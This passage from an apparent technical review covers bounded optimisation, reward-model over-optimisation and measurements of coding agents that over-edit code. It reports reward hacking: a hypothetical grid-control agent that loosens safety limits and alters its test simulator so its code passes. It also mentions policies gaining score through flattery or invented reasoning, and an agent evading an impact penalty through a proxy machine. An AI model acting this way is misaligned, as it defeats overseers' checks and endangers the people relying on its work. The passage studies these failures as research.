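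Dima and colleagues therefore separate the aim from the choice of how to meet it. Usually many plans meet a target range, whereas often only one maximises a score, so an agent given a range can use additional safety criteria to choose a plan. For instance, it might walk to the market because that plan has the least variable outcome. But these criteria are rules of thumb, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

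Aiming for an exact probability of success can also backfire. If a cauldron is already 99.9 per cent likely to be full, an agent that aims for exactly 95 per cent has to make success less likely, perhaps by drilling a small hole. A target range of 95 to 100 per cent avoids this, but it allows the agent to pursue certainty again, so the agent needs another limit on its effort.

### Impact penalties

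The fourth design keeps the original score and subtracts a charge for changing the world:

score for the task − weight × impact

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure of impact called relative reachability in 2018. It counts the situations the agent has made harder to reach, compared with some other state of the world. A situation's reachability is 1 if it already holds, 0 if the agent cannot bring it about, and otherwise lower the more steps it requires. Breaking a vase counts heavily because no action will make the vase whole again, while putting it on the wrong shelf counts very little.

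The designers have to decide which state of the world to use for the comparison, and the obvious choices cause problems. Suppose they use the starting state, and a person is about to eat a meal. Eating the meal can't be undone, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the meal away first.

Suppose the baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. A conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards the edge, where it would fall and break, and the agent earns 10 points for lifting it off. Without the agent, the vase would now be broken, so the baseline is a broken vase. Suppose also that each step needed to reach a state multiplies its reachability by 0.9. If the agent would need two steps to break the rescued vase, the reachability of "broken" has dropped from 1 to 0.81. That is a loss of 0.19, or 0.095 when averaged over the two possible states, whole and broken. With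 a weight of 10, the agent loses 0.95 points for every step that the vase stays whole.

Over 20 steps, an agent that leaves the vase safe collects 10 points but loses 19 to the penalty, for a total score of −9. If it collects its 10 points and puts the vase straight back on the belt, it is penalized for only about two steps and scores about 8, so the penalty gives it a reason to undo its own success.

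Krakovna and colleagues built both situations as small grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares. To avoid these incentives, they compared the result of each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so returning it to the belt now counts as harm. Similarly, if the agent does nothing, the person eats the meal, so the agent gets no penalty for that.

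This comparison has a weakness too, because it may penalize the agent for preventing damage that the agent would otherwise have caused. Suppose the agent opens a door to leave the house, and wind will soon blow through and knock over a vase. If the agent does nothing from then on, the vase breaks, so closing the door to save it counts as a change. To penalize the agent for opening the door, the designers would also need to predict the delayed effects of that action.

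In 2019, Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which uses a list of other goals in place of a list of situations. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each of those goals afterward, compared with how well it could if it did nothing. It loses reward for any difference, whether its ability has risen or fallen. If the broom seized the town's water supply, it would become better able to pursue many other goals, so it would receive a large penalty. But the agent might avoid the penalty by building a second machine to do the disruptive work while its own abilities stay the same.

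Neither measure suits over-fixing in code very well. Developers store earlier versions of their code, so an agent that rewrites a whole file can restore the old one in a single step. Relative reachability would therefore barely penalize the rewrite, although somebody still has to read it. In the earlier example, reviewing such a rewrite took work equivalent to 40 units, and penalizing the agent directly for that work would be more useful than applying a general measure of impact.

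### Choosing the limits

All of these designs need someone to specify how much is enough, usually the people who build or operate the system.

| Design | What they have to choose | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | An aspiration level | What users would accept and what is attainable |
| Quantilizer | A baseline and the fraction q | How much harm the baseline does and how much more people would tolerate |
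| Aspiration-based agent | A range for each quantity | When too much or too little becomes harmful |
| Impact penalty | A comparison state, a set of situations or goals, and a weight | What would happen without the agent and how much disruption the task justifies |

People who use a system's output can often give an aspiration level or a range. A shop manager knows how long customers will wait for a page to load, and a household knows how many apples it eats.

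The fraction q is harder to set because it depends on rare events. Suppose the developers in a baseline have completed 10,000 tasks without a disaster. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might then cause a disaster in up to 3 per cent of its tasks. To lower this limit to 0.1 per cent with the same evidence, its designers would have to raise q to about 0.3, which would make the quantilizer little better than the baseline.

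The weight of an impact penalty has no natural unit. Designers can start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent can just complete the task. This is safer than starting low, but they need a place to test the agent where mistakes do no damage.

### Tests on language models

A language model already provides a baseline, since it gives each possible answer some probability, but turning it into a quantilizer is harder. In a discussion published by the research organisation Forethought, a co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AI systems said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

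A common method called best-of-n approximates a quantilizer without any training. The model writes n answers, and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. If the model alone would give an answer with probability p, that answer appears among the n with probability at most np, so the system can't give it more than n times as often as the model alone would. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

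*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect for a made-up set of five outputs, where the highest-scoring output is rare and almost worthless. A single sample has an average true value of 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples raises this average to a maximum of 0.68, at n = 8 in the paper's figures. At n = 100 the average is 0.29, slightly below that of a single sample, and it approaches 0.10 as n grows.

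*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes how the system chooses among the n answers by subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers unlike those the model typically gives. A learned score is less reliable for such answers. The cap of n still applies, since the system can only choose from answers the model has written. However, the penalty also makes the system less likely to choose an unusual answer that is very good.

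*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of satisficing on a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The system, Bartleby, decides which of several proposed actions a software agent may take. It rates each action from 0 to 4 on four goals, such as efficiency and system integrity. The operator sets an aspiration level and an absolute floor for each goal. If no action meets all the aspiration levels, Bartleby lowers the level for a less important goal by one step, but never below its floor. If every action falls below at least one floor, Bartleby rejects them all.

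A version that had to choose one of the proposed actions never refused, even when every action was destructive. Hegelich and colleagues then trained a version that could reject every action but had no aspiration levels or floors. In one set of tests where all the actions were unacceptable, it refused every time, as Bartleby did. A system can therefore learn to refuse without aspiration levels or floors, as long as refusal is one of its options.

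The levels and floors made more difference when operators changed their priorities. The simple version with the extra option never adapted. In paired tests of changed priorities, Bartleby adapted correctly in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for a version that received the operator's levels and floors as part of its text input. When operators changed a floor instead, the figures were 50 per cent for Bartleby and 25 per cent for the text-input version.

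On a separate set of 200 cases, however, the version with text input got 85.5 per cent right and Bartleby 81.5 per cent. Bartleby had scored 51.5 per cent on these cases before the researchers corrected a problem with the order of items in its input. Bartleby also refused more often when it should have acted. In tests that included a safe action, it rejected everything 29 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the simple version with the extra option.

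## Training against a learned score for too long

Satisficers, quantilizers and similar designs limit a system when it chooses an action. Developers also have to decide how long to train a system, and a score that keeps rising gives them no reason to stop. For a language model, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. These predictions are a proxy for people's judgement, so if training goes on too long, the predicted approval can keep rising while the answers get worse.

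Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual way to build a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The network gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the network to reduce

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Developers can then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, without asking people about each one.

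### A large model in place of people

Finding out when the answers stop improving would require people to judge a great many of them, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons.

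They then optimised a language model, called the policy, against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others. Throughout, they recorded the gold score, which the optimisation never used. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34.

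The proxy picked an answer about potholes from 30,000 answers. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model. It doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and human preferences, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation.

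### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by its KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the new policy gives it with probability P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

using natural logarithms. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a model that split its answers evenly between two options now gives one of them 90 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. For picking the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

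Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. These curves fitted the gold scores well:

best of n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger a means more improvement, and a larger b means an earlier fall.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The first curve's slope is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/2b, with a gold score of a²/4b. The second curve's slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. It therefore peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times that distance.

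Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.2 for picking the best of n answers. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Suppose also that the proxy score is 1.2d. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line with d, although a straight line didn't fit them exactly.)

| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
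| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 4.30 | 1.02 |

Between 1,400 and 60,000 answers, the proxy reports a gain of 0.80 while the gold score falls by 0.09.

The peak is also too late to stop if there is any deduction for producing answers, because over-fixing then begins well before over-optimisation. With a deduction of 0.001 points for writing and scoring each answer, the best number of answers is about 74, for a net gain of 1.08. Going on to 1,400 would add less than 0.1 to the gold score but more than a point to the total deduction, leaving an overall net loss of 0.15.

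For reinforcement learning, suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. The gold score then peaks at 2.2, where d = exp(2), or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

The best-of-n curve was chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

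If the proxy's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, they would only slow the rise in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists agreeing with the user and making up reasoning as other ways for a policy to raise its score.

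### Later tests of the curves

Some training methods use people's comparisons directly, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The evidence that the curve has a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence that it contains a logarithm.

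A more serious correction concerns how to choose a proxy. Gao and colleagues had suggested that reward models that predict preferences equally well on a fixed test would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested the link between accuracy and usefulness in creative writing. The proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories. Some reasoned in writing first, and others gave only a verdict. The 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs.

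The proxies that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against verdict-only proxies reached a higher peak rating. The researchers used Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into ratings. The policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned first peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later version about 85 per cent of the time. The policy trained against a verdict-only proxy of the same size peaked at 961.

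Raychev and colleagues also used a reasoning proxy that they had not trained to judge stories. It agreed with the gold model on only 60 per cent of fixed test pairs, compared with 83 per cent for the trained version. Yet the policy optimised against it finished with a rating of 542, higher than the policy optimised against the trained proxy. If developers had stopped both runs at their peaks, the trained proxy would have produced a much better policy.

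The two kinds of proxy also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so written reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, a developer can't rely on a fixed accuracy test to decide how long to train, and has to keep checking the policy's answers against a better judge as training changes them.

### Penalties and budgets

Developers can make stopping part of the objective by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

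proxy score − w × KL

If the proxy score is cd, where c is a constant, the total is cd − wd², which is highest at d = c/(2w). Doubling the weight w therefore halves the distance at which the policy settles.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. A policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point got the same gold score with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

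The KL penalty stands in for the growing risk that the proxy is wrong. It resembles the 5 units subtracted for each fix in the ten-fault program, but a change in a model's probabilities burdens nobody by itself, so designers have to find the penalty's weight by experiment.

On the reinforcement-learning curve, a policy stopped at r times the best distance gets r(1 − log r) times the best gold score, so stopping too early or too late lowers the score.

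| Penalty weight, compared with the best weight | Distance moved, compared with the best distance | Share of the best gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1/4 | 60% |
| 2 times | 1/2 | 85% |
| The same | 1 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 61% |
| 1/4 | 4 | −155% |

Designers who are unsure of the right KL penalty should set it too high rather than too low. A penalty four times too heavy still achieves more than half of the possible gain, while one four times too light makes the policy worse than it was before training. This asymmetry is absent in factory adjustments, where a band ten times too wide does as much harm as one ten times too narrow.

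They can also set a fixed budget and stop when the KL divergence reaches it. The right budget depends on how much the proxy has learned, a relationship Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the true scores of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true score is at most

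s√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a budget above log(1 + 2pM) can't raise it. If p is 1, this point is about 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore supports a budget less than twice as large and raises the limit on the gain by only 37 per cent.

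Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. Log M fitted that proxy almost as well, but its square root fitted the larger proxies better. They tested best-of-n and a related way of reweighting sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning, where over-optimisation may use up the budget differently.

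### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break down, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that designers can find a safe stopping point if they know how inaccurate the proxy might be.

They studied small decision problems, such as crossing a grid. In their analysis, each way of behaving is a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward is an arrow in the same space, and behaviour earns more reward the further it lies in the arrow's direction. The true reward and the proxy are two arrows with an angle θ between them.

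The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. When training reaches a face, it can only move along that face, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward begins to fall.

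Let φ be the angle between the current direction of training and the proxy. The true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, so it is at most φ + θ away from the direction of training. As long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, another step must raise the true reward. This condition is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of what training would gain by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Training should stop when this share falls below 50 per cent if θ is at most 30 degrees, or below 17 per cent if θ is at most 10 degrees. The rule works as a significance threshold, stopping training when the gains are too small for the change in behaviour they require.

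Karwowski and colleagues tried many combinations of environments and rewards. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule has to stop before any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though many of them would have kept rising. In the other experiments, where the true reward didn't fall, stopping early could only reduce it.

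The guarantee also depends on θ. If designers overestimate the proxy's accuracy, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. They can estimate θ by having experts judge some of the behaviour. For a language model, however, even describing all possible behaviours as points in space would be impractical, so developers would need an approximation.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy close to the starting model cannot gain much from the proxy's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this is false if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

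Suppose the starting model's answers score above t on the proxy with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it gives answers scoring above t with probability 1/t. These answers are rare but score high enough to raise the average proxy score by about 1 point or more. The table shows the KL divergence for this case and for a light-tailed one, where the starting model's probability is exp(−t).

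| t | How often the new policy scores above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

When the proxy scores have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in average score with a smaller and smaller KL penalty by making its high-scoring answers rarer and more extreme. The average score can even grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the high scores are errors, the true quality of the answers barely changes.

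The penalty fails because KL divergence is an average over all of the policy's answers. In the first row of the table, the new policy gives the extreme answers 10,000 times as often as before, but they are still only 1 per cent of its output. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give them at most 100 times as often as before.

Limiting each answer's probability does not make a bad proxy useful, though. Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that accepts any answer whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to the starting model's level.

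These results show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing that would let a policy raise its average score much with little KL divergence. A policy that produced the best text from the search 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search did not cover all possible text, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

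Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. That seems to conflict with the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think true quality fell because the errors depended on quality. For example, if the proxy makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the highest scores will all go to mediocre answers, even if the errors are light-tailed.

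Designers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the proxy score, but a cap causes problems when extreme scores reflect real outcomes. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that an automated stock trader with its reward capped at both ends would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Why a limited system can use a poor proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the same imperfect proxy can be useful for a limited system and disastrous for a very capable one. The paper considers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system achieves them. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes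 the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could not do this much damage because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe under full optimisation. The minimum has the form

D/p

where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. If p is one in a million, the designers have to supply a million times D, because most of the safe outcomes they describe will turn out to be impossible.

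This theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences are not like that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that p may be just as small for a group. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable agent could nearly always achieve something as broad as "the lights stay on", which would make the minimum small. However, outcomes in such a broad group would not all have the same value, because some ways of keeping the lights on are terrible.

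Their theorem on limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law, starts with a system that knows nothing about its surroundings or people's preferences and picks at random among the plans that look best on that basis. The designers then give the system a proxy and apply some optimisation pressure, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to its original choices. Under the theorem, however little information the designers can supply, there is some proxy they could specify with that information, and some amount of pressure, that will give a better result on average than the original choices.

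The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small positive factor, plus random noise. As optimization begins, the average true value of the chosen plan rises at a rate equal to that factor times the variance of the plans' true values. This rate is positive as long as some plans are better than others. Suppose there are two plans, worth 1 and 0. A random choice is worth 0.5 on average, and a proxy that prefers the better plan only 51 per cent of the time raises this to 0.51. The proxy does little harm when it is wrong, because both plans were already reasonable.

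The theorem assumes a finite number of plans and outcomes, and a system that can predict what each plan will lead to. It shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy that usually ranked the worse plan higher would do harm even under light pressure, and designers can't learn from the theorem which kind they have or how much pressure is safe. "Capability" here means how far the system can move from its original choices, so the result supports restricting a capable system as much as building a weaker one.

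Restriction also limits how much good a system can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as people see what the system does. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between k rounds of training. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round covers d/k and the final gold score is

d(a − b log d + b log k)

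The best distance and the best score are then both k times as large as with one round. In the earlier example, two rounds would raise the peak gold score from 2.2 to 4.4. But Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Each round also needs new comparisons from people, an expense that reward models were supposed to reduce.

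## Coding agents that change more than the bug requires

A test suite can score code without human judgment, but it checks only what the finished program does. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a short Python function with an off-by-one boundary error. Changing one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. This version passed the same five tests, so training that rewards passing tests would score the two repairs equally.

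Researchers gave 20 leading models the same function to repair, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median repair added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model. Newer models did not consistently make smaller changes than the ones they replaced.

### Injected bugs and excess edit distance

The smallest repair for a real bug is usually unknown, so Zhu and colleagues injected one or two small faults into each of the correct solutions to 400 Python problems, for instance by swapping < for <= or shifting an index by one. They kept a faulty function only if it failed its tests. Undoing the faults gives a known small repair, which changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in half the functions and never touches more than two lines.

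The edit distance between two pieces of code is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer piece and call the result d. If C is the faulty function, G the known repair and M the model's repair, then

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known repair changes that one token, so its distance is 0.01. If a model corrects the token but also adds 60 new ones, it makes 61 changes and the function grows to 160 tokens. Its distance is 61/160, or about 0.38, which exceeds the known repair's distance by 0.37. That difference is the model's excess.

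Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess in 95 per cent of cases. However, the measure counts every departure from the known repair as excess, even a reasonable one. An annotator who separately checked 100 repairs with high excess found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and could not decide about 4.

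Some of the larger repairs also changed what the program did. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64 per cent added broad checks or fallbacks, 63 per cent solved the task again in a different way, and 35 per cent altered outputs or side effects. One repair could fall into several categories. In one case the original program wrote its processor measurements as one record per line, and GPT-5.5's repair wrote them as a single array. The tests still passed, but any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

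### Asking the model to preserve the code

The basic request in these experiments ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. On a 100-token function with one wrong token, that is like adding 15 unnecessary tokens instead of about 25. The average pass rate also rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7 per cent.

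The word "complete" in the basic request may have caused some of the additions, since a model could take it to mean that the function was unfinished. If so, the default behaviour looks a little worse here than it would after a plain request to fix a bug. But the second version also included the word, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues tried other wordings on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.

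| Instruction | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and complete the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Also keep as much of the code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The differences in pass rate amount to a few functions out of 400 and could be due to chance. The three-line limit produced the smallest repairs, but it suits this test unusually well because no bug needed more than two lines. If a bug needed ten lines, an agent that kept to the same limit could not repair it properly.

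Extra reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on excess changes. Under the basic request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models Zhu and colleagues compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs noticeably more complex. With the preservation clause, it made DeepSeek V3.2's repairs larger. In a family of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more bugs, but the average excess of their successful repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

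### Patches to whole projects

Coding agents usually work on projects with many files. Researchers often test them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's files, and hidden tests determine whether it resolves the issue.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems with patches by the projects' own developers. All 28 systems added and deleted more lines than the developers, and the median system exceeded them by 122 per cent. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the developers by 406 per cent on average, compared with 96 per cent for systems that did not. The systems that resolved the most issues wrote longer patches than the systems that resolved the fewest.

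In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal changes exceeded the developers by 209 per cent, and systems with no such instruction by 191 per cent. But the systems also differed in their models and designs, and some designers may have added the instruction because their patches were already too long. Zhu and colleagues changed only the instruction and kept the model and the task the same, so their experiment is better evidence that the instruction has an effect, at least on single functions. For whole projects, the effect seems too small to outweigh other differences between systems.

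Total patch size can also be a misleading measure of over-fixing. The four systems whose patches were largest relative to the developers', at least ten times the size, were also the four that most often left tests or bug-reproduction scripts in their patches. A reviewer might welcome a new test and would delete a leftover script.

### Reverting one block at a time

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured whether each change was necessary. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written with the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and the rest for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

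They split every patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then reverted each block on its own and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the block was needed. They did the same with the developers' patches, since people also write code that no test requires.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, which agrees well with the findings of Luo and colleagues. But 61 per cent of the extra edits (those that were unnecessary for passing the hidden tests or that the tests could not check) were to tests, 13 per cent were to documentation and only 21 per cent were to code. When Goel and colleagues counted code alone, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers. On average, 88.7 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4 per cent in a developer's.

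The extra tests had some value. Goel and colleagues injected 1,962 small faults into patched code to see which tests would catch them. The tests that agents had added caught 68 per cent, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46 per cent. In about 5 per cent of cases, the benchmark's hidden tests missed the fault but tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught it. Somebody still has to read and maintain those tests, so whether they count as over-editing depends on how much the project values them.

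The agents' results looked worse on DeepSWE, where tasks ask for new features and 58 per cent of the agents' extra edits were code. On average, 79.7 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, about the same as the 78.5 per cent in the developers' patches. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, but there was no such correlation on SWE-bench Verified.

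### Why size and necessity disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. A patch that changes one line of code and adds a 40-line test is large, but all of its code is needed. Researchers also use different baselines. Zhu and colleagues compare a model's repair with one that only undoes the fault, whereas Goel and colleagues compare agents with developers, who sometimes tidy up nearby code.

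A third reason is that necessity is measured for whole blocks. If a model rewrites 60 neighbouring lines to correct one of them, reverting the block brings back the bug, so all 60 lines count as needed and the patch scores 100 per cent. A patch that corrects the line and adds one line of logging elsewhere scores only 50 per cent. The second patch does better on edit distance, and most reviewers would probably prefer it too.

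A patch with only one code block always scores 100 per cent, which raises the averages, and half of the developers' patches had only one. When Goel and colleagues left such patches out, the average share of needed blocks fell to about 75 per cent for agents and 73 per cent for developers. If we instead pool all the blocks, so that patches with more blocks count for more, about 26 per cent of the agents' blocks and 33 per cent of the developers' were unneeded.

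The way a model edits may also matter. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the model had to write out the whole function again, so changing a line took no more effort than copying it. An agent with an editing tool can replace one passage and leave the rest of the file alone. The two studies also used different models and kinds of task, so comparing them can't show how much the editing method contributes.

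### Code that no test requires

A block of code that isn't needed to pass the tests may still affect the program's behaviour. To check this, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small programs, called probes, that ran the changed code on various inputs. They ran the probes on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's version. Of 3,559 agent-written blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 89 per cent changed the program's behaviour on at least one probe, for example by raising an error on an input that the tests didn't cover.

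| What the probes found | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| The developer's version behaved like the full patch | 35.5% |
| The developer's version behaved like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| The evidence was mixed, or the developer's version matched neither | 8.5% |
| The block made no difference | 11.5% |

In the first row, the agent had written something that the developer also wanted but the tests didn't cover. In the second, the agent had changed behaviour that the developer left unchanged. A reviewer can't skip either kind, because both affect what users see. Only the blocks in the last row were harmless clutter, such as duplicate checks.

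These results also allow a stricter check that counts a block as needed if the tests fail without it or if the developer's version behaves the same way. It reverses the order of agents and developers.

| A code block counts as needed if removing it | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's version has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
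| Makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The middle row favours developers because it uses their own patch as the standard, so any of their blocks that changes behaviour counts as needed, even if nobody asked for it. An agent gets the same credit only if it made the same choice as the developer. The last row applies the same test to both but counts every behaviour, wanted or not. Agents therefore do about as well as developers when measured on whether their code does something, but worse when measured on whether it does what the project's developers chose to do.

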